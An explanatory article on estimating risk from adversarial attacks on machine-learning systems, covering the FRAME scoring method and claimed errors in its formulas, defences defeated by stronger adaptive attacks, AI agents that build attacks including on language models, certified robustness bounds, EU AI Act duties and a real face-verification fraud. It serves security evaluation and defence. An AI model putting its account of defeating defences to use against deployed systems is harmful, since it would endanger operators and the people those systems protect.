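The likelihoods of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are standard CVSS values for flaws that are hard, moderately hard and easy to exploit. Bitton and colleagues reuse them for attacks with low, medium and high performance, but nobody measured them as success rates. The 2021 paper also prints the rule for attacks on models backwards, with 0.35 for high performance and 0.71 for low, though the worked example uses the sensible order. Following the printed rule gives 0.203 for the poisoning path and 0.201 for the direct one, which reverses the company's priorities.

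As in the bank example, each likelihood should also be conditional on the steps before it. If anyone who broke into the web server could certainly break into the database too, the risk of the poisoning path would rise from 0.10 to 0.16.

### The FRAME questionnaire and score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method for people who know their own system well but have no expertise in attacking models. The method covers nearly 80 types of attack. Only five use adversarial examples to cause a wrong answer, and the rest include poisoning, stealing the model, extracting private training data and slowing the system down.

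The method works as follows.

1. The operator picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven concern how severe various kinds of damage would be, eighteen concern how feasible attacks are for this attacker, and four describe the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system.
2. The answers about severity and feasibility become numbers between 0 and 1. A table that the researchers prepared with expert help lists the feasibility factors and types of damage relevant to each attack.
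3. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the relevant feasibility answers. It does this once for a digital version of the attack and once for a physical one.
4. It takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results, so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
5. It looks up a success rate for each version of the attack in a dataset of published results.
6. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood, and multiplies the likelihood by the impact to get the score.

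In symbols, for an attack $a$ in mode $m$ (digital or physical),

$$N_m(a) = \frac{\log\big(F_m(a) + \varepsilon\big) - \min_m}{\max_m - \min_m}, \qquad L_m(a) = N_m(a) \times SR_m(a)$$

$$L(a) = 1 - \big(1 - L_{\text{dig}}(a)\big)\big(1 - L_{\text{phys}}(a)\big), \qquad S(a) = \min\big(10 \times L(a) \times I(a),\ 10\big)$$

Here $F_m$ is the product of the feasibility answers, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The minimum and maximum are taken over the logarithms for all attacks in that mode. $SR_m$ is the published success rate, $I$ is the impact, and $S$ is the final score. The overall likelihood $L$ is the chance that at least one of the two versions works, assuming the two are independent.

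Some attacks are impossible for a particular attacker, so FRAME sets their scores to zero regardless of the multiplication. A white-box attack gets a zero if the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model or full access to its workings, and an attack that needs similarity scores gets a zero if the attacker can't see them.

FRAME bases the success rate on the closest matches in the dataset. If published results match both the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise, it relaxes the matching criteria step by step and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count more.

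### An invented face-based entry system

Suppose an office door opens when a camera recognises an employee's face. The operator considers an outsider who wants to get in, and rules out digital attacks because the camera's cable is inside the wall. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The outsider could wear a face mask printed with a pattern made using a surrogate model. The relevant feasibility answers are as follows.

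| Factor | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Manual design of the model's input features | None, which helps the attacker | 1.0 |
| Checks on inputs before recognition | Basic | 0.5 |
| Ease of getting similar training photographs | Medium | 0.5 |
| Attacker's knowledge of the model | Very little | 0.1 |
| Ease of presenting something to the camera | Easy | 0.8 |

The product for the mask is 0.02. The attacker could instead try one pattern after another at the door and learn from whether it opens. This decision-based attack needs no surrogate, so the data and knowledge factors don't apply, but it depends on feedback from the system. If the feedback answer is 0.5, the product is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose this is the most feasible attack on the list, and the least feasible has a product of 0.0002. The mask is then two thirds of the way up a logarithmic scale between them.

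The dataset has no exact match for the mask. Close matches succeeded 55% of the time on average and looser matches 75%. If close matches have three times the weight of looser ones, the estimated success rate is (3 × 55% + 75%) / 4 = 60%. Suppose the estimate for the decision-based attack is 70%. The operator rates the damage from a wrongly opened door as 0.8.

| | Printed mask | Repeated attempts at the door |
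|---|---|---|
| Product of feasibility answers | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled feasibility | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Published success rate | 60% | 70% |
| Likelihood | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Impact | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score out of 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

The operator should apparently worry more about repeated attempts, although the door might have a receptionist beside it or lock after five failures, far fewer tries than such attacks usually need. The questionnaire has no question about the number of attempts, and experts who reviewed FRAME suggested adding one.

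### Two errors in the printed formulas

The example uses an impact of 0.8 because the operator rated the damage as 0.8. The formula printed in the paper gives a different answer:

$$I(a) = \prod_{i \in M_I(a)} \big(1 - \text{Score}(i)\big)$$

where $M_I(a)$ is the set of types of damage that the attack can do, and $\text{Score}(i)$ is the severity of each. For the door, the formula gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the mask's score falls from 3.2 to 0.8. If the operator decided that a break-in would be a catastrophe and raised the severity to 1, the score would fall to zero. The accompanying text describes an impact that rises with the number of types of damage and their severity, so the researchers probably meant

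$$I(a) = 1 - \prod_{i \in M_I(a)} \big(1 - \text{Score}(i)\big)$$

With two types of damage rated 0.8 and 0.5, this version gives 0.9, while the printed one gives 0.1.

The software behind the published results almost certainly uses something like the second version. The top attack on an email filter scored 7.48, and since the likelihood can't exceed 1, the impact must be at least 0.748. Under the printed formula, the filter's owners would have had to rate the damage at about 0.25 or less, yet they described this attack as one of their most serious threats. The mistake therefore matters mainly to anyone who implements FRAME from the paper.

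The second error affects a published result. Shapira and colleagues show how to update a score after a defence, using the example of adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples. They multiply the old score by the success rate that attacks have against retrained models:

$$S'(a) = S(a) \times SR_{\text{retrain}}(a)$$

The old score already contains a success rate, so this multiplies two success rates together. The new rate should replace the old one. When only one version of the attack is possible, that means

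$$S'(a) = S(a) \times \frac{SR_{\text{retrain}}(a)}{SR(a)}$$

Suppose retraining cuts the mask's success rate from 60% to 20%. The paper's formula lowers the score from 3.2 to 0.64, while replacing the old rate with the new one lowers it to 1.07. If retraining had no effect and the rate stayed at 60%, the score should stay at 3.2, but the paper's formula would cut it to 1.92.

The paper applies this adjustment to a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site. The main threat was a fake review altered by trial and error until the model ranked it highly. With a success rate of 30% after retraining, the attack's score fell from 5.984 to 1.795 and its rank from first to fourth. The paper doesn't give the original success rate, but it must have been at least 59.8% to produce a score of 5.984, assuming that a review can only be altered digitally. Replacing the original rate with 30% would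 therefore give a score between 1.8 and 3.0. At the upper end of that range, the attack would still rank first, because the next highest score is 2.849. An operator who relied on the published adjustment might wrongly conclude that retraining had dealt with the main threat.

Shapira and colleagues posted the paper in August 2025, and no later version that corrects either formula seems to have appeared.

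### What the rescaling removes

Rescaling feasibility causes a less obvious problem. In the door example, repeated attempts are ten times as feasible as the mask based on the raw products, but only 1.5 times as feasible after rescaling. Shapira and colleagues use the logarithm to stop very high values from dominating the ranking, which is reasonable for a readable list, but the result is no longer a probability. If the feasibility answers were real probabilities, the mask attack would have a 0.02 × 60% = 1.2% chance of being possible and working, compared with a FRAME "likelihood" of 40%.

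Rescaling also makes each score depend on the other attacks. The formula as printed multiplies every physical attack's feasibility by the same answer about how easily the attacker can present something to the sensor. Changing that answer shifts all the logarithms by the same amount, and subtracting the minimum removes the shift. Suppose the operator hires a guard who makes it ten times harder to present anything to the camera, so the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The mask's raw feasibility drops from 0.02 to 0.002, but the highest value on the list also drops, from 0.2 to 0.02, and the lowest from 0.0002 to 0.00002. The mask is still two thirds of the way up the logarithmic scale, so it scores 3.2 as before. If $\varepsilon$ is not negligible, the score changes a little, but much less than the risk does.

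A FRAME score therefore compares an attack with others on the same system. It can't show that a system has become safer overall, or that a door with a top score of 4 is safer than one with a top score of 6. Operators who need to compare a risk with the price of a guard would do better with an estimate in money. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* (2026) estimates risk this way by simulating losses from attacks on models, using assumed likelihoods and ranges of damage. Such estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions, but a reader can at least see what each number is supposed to measure.

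FRAME's likelihood also leaves out how often anyone attempts the attack. The questionnaire covers what a chosen attacker could do, so an operator facing several kinds of attacker has to complete it several times. Like FaceSec, FRAME has no weights for combining the results based on how common each kind of attacker is. Published success rates don't measure what real attackers choose to do.

### Success rates borrowed from the literature

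Shapira and colleagues built the dataset by searching selected journals and conferences for papers published since 2010 on attacks. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the type of attack, the model it targeted and the success rate from each paper. To check the results, they scored the accuracy of 50 randomly chosen records by hand, and the average score was 0.8.

The paper doesn't report which details were wrong. A wrong title would be harmless, but a wrong success rate would matter because the FRAME score is proportional to it. If GPT-4o recorded a 90% success rate for the mask when the correct rate was 60%, the mask's score would be 4.8 instead of 3.2. Recording the wrong type of attack could also matter, because FRAME uses the type to find matching records.

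Even a success rate extracted correctly from a paper may be a poor estimate for a deployed product. Papers define success differently, so averaging their rates mixes different probabilities. Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail. For hiding attacks on road signs, FRAME would have used the published rates, which were far higher than the rates measured on commercial cars.

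The published scores give some reason to doubt that FRAME matches records closely to each system. In four of the six systems that the researchers tested, the top score was either 7.48 or 5.984, which is exactly 80% of 7.48. The simplest explanation is that the same attack had a likelihood of 0.748 on all four systems, and that the owners of two rated its impact as 1.0 and the owners of the other two as 0.8. But one of these systems filters emails, one ranks product photographs, and two process text written by shoppers or sellers. If FRAME had found closely matching results for each, the success rates would probably have differed, so it seems to have fallen back on the same broad average for all four.

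Success rates from published studies are still useful for an initial assessment because they can separate attacks that have often worked from ones that hardly ever have. Shapira and colleagues also record digital and physical rates separately, which many summaries don't. In their dataset, digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that had both. An operator who has tested an attack on the actual system should use that result instead of the published average.

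### Six systems and three experts

The researchers tried FRAME on six systems in use at various organisations:

- a model that scores product reviews
- a malware filter for email
- a program that directs traffic in a mobile phone network
- a model that ranks product photographs by quality
- a program that directs a communications satellite's beams
- a model that judges how relevant products are to a search

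None of the systems in the validation recognises faces, voices or road signs. The closest is the model that ranks photographs, but sellers upload those as files. None of the top five attacks on any system involved showing an object to a camera or playing a sound to a microphone. The validation therefore hardly tested the physical part of FRAME, which matters most for the door.

Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire. They then saw the highest-ranked attacks and, in all six cases, broadly agreed that these were the most serious risks. Three experts on attacks also reviewed the description of each system and FRAME's results, discussed them and filled in one joint questionnaire. They rated the overall accuracy of the rankings at 8, 9 or 10 out of 10, with an average of 9.

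This shows that people who know the field find the rankings sensible, which matters because a method that put obscure attacks first would be no use to an operator. But the experts saw the rankings before giving their opinions, and it is easier to agree with a plausible list than to produce the same list independently. They also answered jointly, so their answers count as one opinion per system, not three. The owners' agreement is even weaker evidence, because the scores depend on the owners' own answers about which kinds of damage would be worst.

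The rankings were also fairly predictable. A decision-based attack with adversarial examples came first on five of the six systems and third on the other. Always putting that attack first would have matched FRAME's top choice on those five systems without a questionnaire or a dataset. In 2021, the eight experts consulted by Bitton and colleagues had already placed the same kind of attack among the most severe. The validation didn't compare FRAME with such a simple rule, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the method adds.

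Nobody ran the attacks or checked whether attackers later used them. The 9 out of 10 figure therefore measures agreement, not how often FRAME predicts attacks correctly. A stronger test would have the experts rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's list. Better still, testers could run high-scoring and low-scoring attacks on the same system and see whether the high-scoring ones succeed more often.

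### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

Operators in the European Union will soon have a legal reason to assess these attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples and poisoning among the attacks that providers should guard against. The law calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate", so it doesn't require a particular defence.

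These duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July 2026, postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the official text, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The compliance company Modulos lists the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline.

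Whether the law covers a recognition system depends on its use. Annex III lists remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd, as high-risk. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so the bank's face login would probably not count as high-risk under that heading.

Article 15 sets no risk score and no attack success rate that a system must meet. It calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the annotated text in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*. This definition is closer to the operational risk described in the first section than to a FRAME score, in which likelihood is relative to other attacks.

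Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into concrete procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the duties were delayed partly so that companies could have the standards first. It is unclear whether any of the standards will prescribe a way to score attack risk. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2024) found shortcomings in the legal provisions and hoped to inform the work on standards and benchmarks.

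For now, *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests what evidence a provider might keep. Its yes-or-no items include whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A FRAME ranking could help a provider decide which attacks to include in those tests, but the provider would still need reports of completed tests to satisfy the checklist.

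## Stronger attacks and bounds on untried ones

The published success rates that FRAME uses depend on how good the attack generators were. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used better attacks to defeat about twenty image-classifier defences that had passed their developers' own tests.

### Defences that failed a second test

Studies of defences usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Two teams re-tested published defences in 2018. Uesato and colleagues used a search that needs no gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used gradients but repaired them where a defence had made them useless. Each cell below gives the accuracy in the earlier test, then under the stronger attack.

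| Defence | Search without gradients | Search with repaired gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 75% → below 10% | 46% → 9% |
| Cleaning the image with a denoising network | 75% → 0% | – |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% → below 1% | 32.8% → 0% |
| Coarse encoding of pixel values plus adversarial training | – | 80% → 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 47% → below 47% | held at 47% |

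An operator who trusted the first PixelDefend figure would have estimated the adversarial risk at 25%, when it was above 90%. The two teams started from different accuracy figures for PixelDefend, probably because their test conditions differed, but both ended with accuracy below 10%.

The defense in the fourth row did worse than adversarial training alone, which gave 47%. The developers believed that adding their encoding had raised this to 80%, but the combination gave only 30%. They had trained the model against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

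These are white-box results. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the denoising network in the second row was real progress against attackers who don't know about the defence, so its 0% does not apply to an operator who faces only such attackers.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that were presented at one 2018 conference as secure against white-box attacks but had no formal proof. They defeated six completely and one partly. The other two both used forms of adversarial training.

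Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from leading conferences. In most cases, they reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of an ordinary baseline model. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it for their own.

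The pattern continued in 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, reports that defences that clean images with a diffusion model lose their robustness once testers calculate the gradients correctly and sample the defence's randomness properly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested image compression as a defence for an AI agent viewing web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The test covered only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals around the two figures don't overlap.

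### Why the generators missed the errors

In all these cases, the models made errors that the first attack generator failed to find. Projected gradient descent uses the gradient to determine whether making a pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss. If a defence first rounds every pixel to one of ten levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. A somewhat larger change within the limit could still cause an error.

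Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient. Randomness can have a similar effect, because the best direction for one random resizing may be wrong for the next. Very long calculations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences had one of these problems, often without their developers intending it.

A tester can look for signs of a failed search without knowing a better attack. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search misses. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the image with a different one.

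The original results for the coarse encoding included such a sign. The white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but images transferred from another model cut it to 67%. In FaceSec, projected gradient descent likewise did worse against ArcFace50 when the attacker knew the architecture than when the attacker knew nothing.

### AutoAttack as a standard minimum

Many testers had also chosen poor settings for their attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds on it. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is a black-box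 search that uses no gradients.

One of the gradient attacks also has a new loss function. Suppose a model gives its three most likely answers scores of 10, 7 and 5, and the first is correct. The usual loss depends on the probability of the correct answer, which is about 95%. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100, every decision stays the same, but the probability becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The new loss is

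$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest scores, in order, and the correct answer is still in first place. It equals −0.6 both before and after the multiplication. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel until they rescaled the scores.

When AutoAttack was run on more than 50 models from 35 papers, accuracy was lower than the papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was more than 10% lower. Testing every model with the same attacks also makes results easier to compare, since developers can no longer choose an attack that favors their model.

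Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as proof of security. A fixed set of attacks can miss an unusual weakness. The threat models they consider also limit how much the image file can change, which excludes attacks using spectacle frames or stickers. Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made attack software without checking that it works, especially for regulatory purposes.

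### AI agents that build attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later helped build a benchmark of how far AI agents can do this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that their best combination of agents broke 37% of real defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones.

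In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain that they started from more than 600,000 papers and ended with 51 real defences they could get to run, plus 24 exercises. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than a set limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level.

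An agent's failure to break a defence is only weak evidence that the defence is good. The best agent in the earlier version broke 11 of the 51 real defences. In 20 of its 40 failures, it never got the defence running in the required form, so it never reached the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. These models are also more than a year old, and current agents would probably do considerably better.

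More recently, agents have both invented attacks and run known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave agents a written plan for testing medical prediction models, including step-by-step instructions for attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, at a total cost of \$12 and \$8 respectively.

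That is less than a dollar per test, but an agent's tests can be only as thorough as the plan it follows. The gradient attack in Eniolade's plan takes a single step and is much weaker than projected gradient descent. Even a correct run could therefore underestimate the risk.

### What cheaper attacks do to an earlier estimate

The agents in the 2025 benchmark cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, depending on the model, while an expert working by hand may need days. Attackers also save money, and Meyers (2025) argues in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that adversarial examples are often cheap enough to generate to give attackers a computational advantage over defenders.

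The bank in the first section had an operational risk of \$2 per account per year. Now suppose that an agent can build the attack, so the share of attackers able to carry it out doubles from 25% to 50%, and attempts triple from 1% to 3% of accounts. If 80% of attacks still succeed and half of those still go unnoticed, the risk becomes

$$3\% \times 50\% \times 80\% \times 50\% \times \$2{,}000 = \$12$$

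The success rate in the laboratory is still 80%, so repeating the same test would show no increase in risk. If the agent also finds a better attack that succeeds 95% of the time, the risk rises further, to \$14.25. Most of the increase comes from factors the laboratory test did not measure.

The number of attempts may also jump instead of rising gradually as this attack gets cheaper to prepare. An attacker has a 40% chance of taking \$2,000 unnoticed, which is worth \$800 on average. A rational criminal won't attempt the attack if preparing it costs \$1,000 per account, but every account becomes worth attacking if the cost falls to \$100.

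An attack-based estimate, including Klemenc and Trittenbach's estimate of undetected damage, should therefore include a date and a description of the attacks used. Cheap agents at least make the tests easier to repeat. Running the most expensive agent on all 51 real defences would have cost less than \$200.

However, the benchmark gives the agent the defence's source code, which someone attacking a commercial product usually lacks, so operators shouldn't use the agent's success rates in their estimates without adjusting them.

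### Certificates for single inputs

A tester can try to prove that no attack works, rather than search for one. A model has certified robustness on an input if there is a proof that no permitted alteration of that input changes the model's answer.

One kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a face matcher gives a stranger's photograph a similarity score of 0.25, the operating threshold is 0.40, and a change of one unit in the photograph can raise the score by at most 0.03. To raise the score by the required 0.15, an attacker must change the photograph by at least 5 units, whatever algorithm they use.

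Other methods replace the search for the worst alteration with an easier problem whose answer is guaranteed to be at least as bad. If the gap between the two answers is large, the method may fail to certify an input that is safe. Uesato and colleagues note that developers can train a model to keep this gap small.

Certificates are hard to get for large recognition models. According to *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Approximating it for a single image often takes minutes, and an underestimate can't certify robustness. The theory also requires a standard measure of distance between images, which doesn't suit changes such as shifting or brightening the image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial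 Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines provable guarantees with scalability and practical robustness.

Zhang and Sun offer a faster alternative called RobFace, a fixed collection of altered face images that tend to fool many systems. The tester runs the system on these images and counts the errors, without using gradients or a search. This is more than 200 times as fast as the existing methods. The alterations include small pixel changes, accessories and natural changes such as image distortion. A tester can randomise the collection using a secret number to stop developers from fitting their systems to the test.

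Testing with RobFace is fast but gives no guarantees. Zhang and Sun chose the images so that the results correlate with those of slower methods, including projected gradient descent. But correlated results can still differ in size. If three systems have true adversarial risks of 40%, 60% and 80%, estimates of 10%, 20% and 30% would correlate with them perfectly. RobFace is therefore more useful for comparing versions of a system than for estimating the chance that an attack succeeds. The images also weren't designed for the system under test, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than they do.

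### Bounding risk by complexity

A certificate applies to one input, but an operator needs to know what share of future inputs is vulnerable. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on this share from the training data alone in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*.

Their main example is a model that predicts a range instead of a single value. Given measurements $u$, it predicts that a quantity $y$ will satisfy

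$$|y - w^\top u - b| \leq \gamma$$

where $w$ and $b$ set the centre of the range, and $\gamma$ is how far it extends to either side. Training looks for a narrow range but charges a penalty for each training point left outside.

Each point also has a region $A$ that contains every alteration the attacker may make. The model fails on a point if any alteration in $A$ falls outside the predicted range. The adversarial risk, as defined in the first section with a loss of 1 for any error, is the share of future points on which the model fails.

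The researchers count the training points that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some alteration in the point's region falls outside the predicted range
- the point itself, or an altered copy of it used in training, lies exactly on the edge of the range

This count, $s$, is called the adversarial complexity. The first condition counts known failures. Counting only these would be too optimistic, because training fitted the model to these same points. The second condition corrects for this by also counting the points on the edge, which determine the range. A model that depends on many such points has adapted closely to its training data and may do worse on new data.

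With $N$ training points, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}^N\left\{\underline{\varepsilon}(s) \leq \text{Risk}_A \leq \overline{\varepsilon}(s)\right\} \geq 1 - \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the accepted chance of drawing such an unrepresentative training set that the limits are wrong. To find the limits when $s$ is less than $N$, solve

$$\binom{N}{s}t^{N-s} - \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=s}^{N-1}\binom{i}{s}t^{i-s} - \frac{\beta}{6N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{4N}\binom{i}{s}t^{i-s} = 0$$

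This equation has two nonnegative solutions. The upper limit is 1 minus the smaller solution, and the lower limit is 1 minus the larger one, or zero if that is negative. As $N$ grows, both limits approach $s/N$.

Campi and colleagues tried this on artificial data and on data from NASA flights of a small remotely piloted aircraft, where the model predicted lift. They trained each model once on the original points and once with altered copies added. All the limits below hold with 99.99% confidence.

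| Data and training | Training points | Complexity | Limits on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, original points | 500 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Artificial, with altered copies | 500 | 7 | 0% to 5.5% |
| Aircraft, original points | 1,350 | 108 | 4.8% to 12.0% |
| Aircraft, with altered copies | 1,350 | 14 | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The two aircraft ranges don't overlap, so training with altered copies almost certainly reduced the risk, but it also made the predicted range 18% wider. The limits cover every alteration in the region, including ones nobody has tried, although training used only 15 altered versions of each point.

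The check against real flights is less convincing than the theorem. No attacker took part, so the researchers treated the differences between flights as the attack. On four flights not used for training, the first aircraft model was wrong for 1.92% of points. They multiplied this by four because an attacker could choose among several alterations, and the result, about 7.7%, lies within the limits. They admit that the multiplier is rough, and any from 3 to 6 would also have put the result within the limits.

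### Conditions that recognition systems may not meet

The guarantee holds only if the training points are drawn independently from the same source as the points that attackers will later alter. An attacker who can choose the easiest starting point, like the one who can upload any prohibited picture, breaks this condition.

The probability of landing exactly on the edge of the range must also be zero. This is a reasonable assumption for a continuous measurement such as lift, but it is harder to ensure when the answer is a label such as "stop sign". Campi and colleagues expect an existing solution for ordinary risk to work here too.

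Training must also be a convex problem, in which any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. Training a neural network isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover the face and sign recognition models in earlier sections. The researchers mention a simpler sign recogniser that it would cover, which encloses pictures of warning signs in a region and accepts any new picture that falls inside. The permitted alterations could include stickers. The researchers expect newer theory to extend the results to non-convex training, but they don't prove it.

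The first condition in the complexity count is the most serious obstacle for neural networks, because the tester must find out whether any alteration in a point's region causes a failure. A short calculation gives the exact answer for the simple ranges above, but for a neural network the tester would probably have to run an attack, which may miss some failures. One of the artificial examples had a complexity of 67 and an upper limit of 22%. If an attack had found only 24 of those 67 points, the tester would have reported an upper limit of 11% without a valid guarantee.

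### Closing in on the risk from both sides

A tester who has certificates can combine them with attacks to bound the share of vulnerable photographs. Suppose the test uses 1,000 photographs and allows changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Attacks succeed on 200, and certificates prove that another 550 are safe within that limit. The remaining 250 are undecided, so between 20% and 45% of the photographs are vulnerable.

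If a better attack fools the model on 100 of the undecided photographs, the lower limit rises to 30%. If better proofs then show that the model is robust on another 50, the upper limit falls to 40%. The gap between the limits shows how much the tester still doesn't know, which an attack success rate alone can't do.

These limits apply to the 1,000 photographs in the test. For future photographs, allowing for sampling error widens the first pair from 20%–45% to about 17%–48% at 95% confidence.

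### Attacks outside the assumed set

An upper limit applies only to the alterations the tester assumed. In the example above, the limit no longer holds if the attacker puts a sticker on the face instead of changing pixels by up to 8 levels. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack designed to break certified defences. A correct proof holds for every alteration in the assumed set, so such an attack must use alterations outside that set or exploit a mistake in applying the proof.

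The limit can still be useful if an operator knows how often attackers go outside the permitted set of changes. Suppose at most 12% of inputs are vulnerable to permitted changes, and 5% of attacks use something else. Even if every attack in that 5% succeeds, the overall success rate is at most 17%. If 60% of attacks use something else, the limit rises to 72%, which is too high to be much use.

Campi and colleagues prove a similar result for data that differ from the training data. Let $\mu$ be a limit on the average distance by which the data have moved, and let each point's region $A$ be a ball of radius $R$. No more than a share $\mu/R$ of the points can have moved farther than $R$, because otherwise the average would exceed $\mu$. The risk on the new data, $\text{Risk}'$, therefore satisfies, with the same confidence as before,

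$$\text{Risk}' \leq \overline{\varepsilon}(s) + \frac{\mu}{R}$$

A larger radius makes the second term smaller but usually increases the complexity, so the tester can try several radii and keep the best. A small correction to the confidence accounts for the extra tries.

In their example, 500 random points lie in a disk of radius 1, and the model is the smallest convex shape that encloses them. It makes an error when a new point falls outside the shape. With an average movement of at most 0.001, the best of 30 radii gave an upper limit of 20.9% on the risk, of which 4.3 percentage points came from $\mu/R$. The first attempt to find a harmful way to move the points produced a risk of 7.2%, and a second that took account of the shape produced 11.8%. The worst possible risk for this shape is therefore between 11.8% and 20.9%, with 99.9% confidence in the upper limit.

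If the average movement were 0.01, the second term at the same radius would be 43 points instead of 4, and the limit would rise to about 60%. A larger radius would lower it, probably to around 40%, which is still about twice the original limit. The tester has to know $\mu$ in advance and can't learn it from the training data.

For a recognition system, the corresponding unknown is the share of attacks that will use untested methods. This share will probably change, because attackers who learn that a system resists small pixel changes have a reason to try a mask, a sticker or a stolen password instead.

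## What attackers of deployed systems have done

The bank in the first section assumed that someone would attempt an attack on 1% of its accounts each year. A laboratory can't check that figure, because its staff choose when to attack, so the evidence has to come from attacks on systems in use. In the best-documented cases, attackers used stolen photographs, forged documents and printed masks. Nobody seems to have documented a criminal attacking a deployed face, voice or road sign recogniser with an adversarial example optimised by an attack generator.

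### Frauds against face verification

*ATLAS* (2020), a database of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, labels each case as an incident or an exercise. Exercises are mostly tests by researchers. One incident is a fraud that two people began in 2018 against the Shanghai tax office's face verification service. They bought personal details and face photographs on a black market, animated the photographs, and fed the resulting video to the service in place of the camera's picture. Once verified as their victims, they issued invoices through the tax system for a shell company.

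The size of the loss is unclear. MITRE reports that the pair collected \$77 million, but the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives \$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, which isn't necessarily money that anyone paid. An operator who used this case to estimate the cost of an attack could overstate it considerably.

The face matcher may well have worked correctly, since the face in the video was the victim's. The check for a live person in front of the camera failed. Testing the matcher with projected gradient descent would have revealed nothing about this risk.

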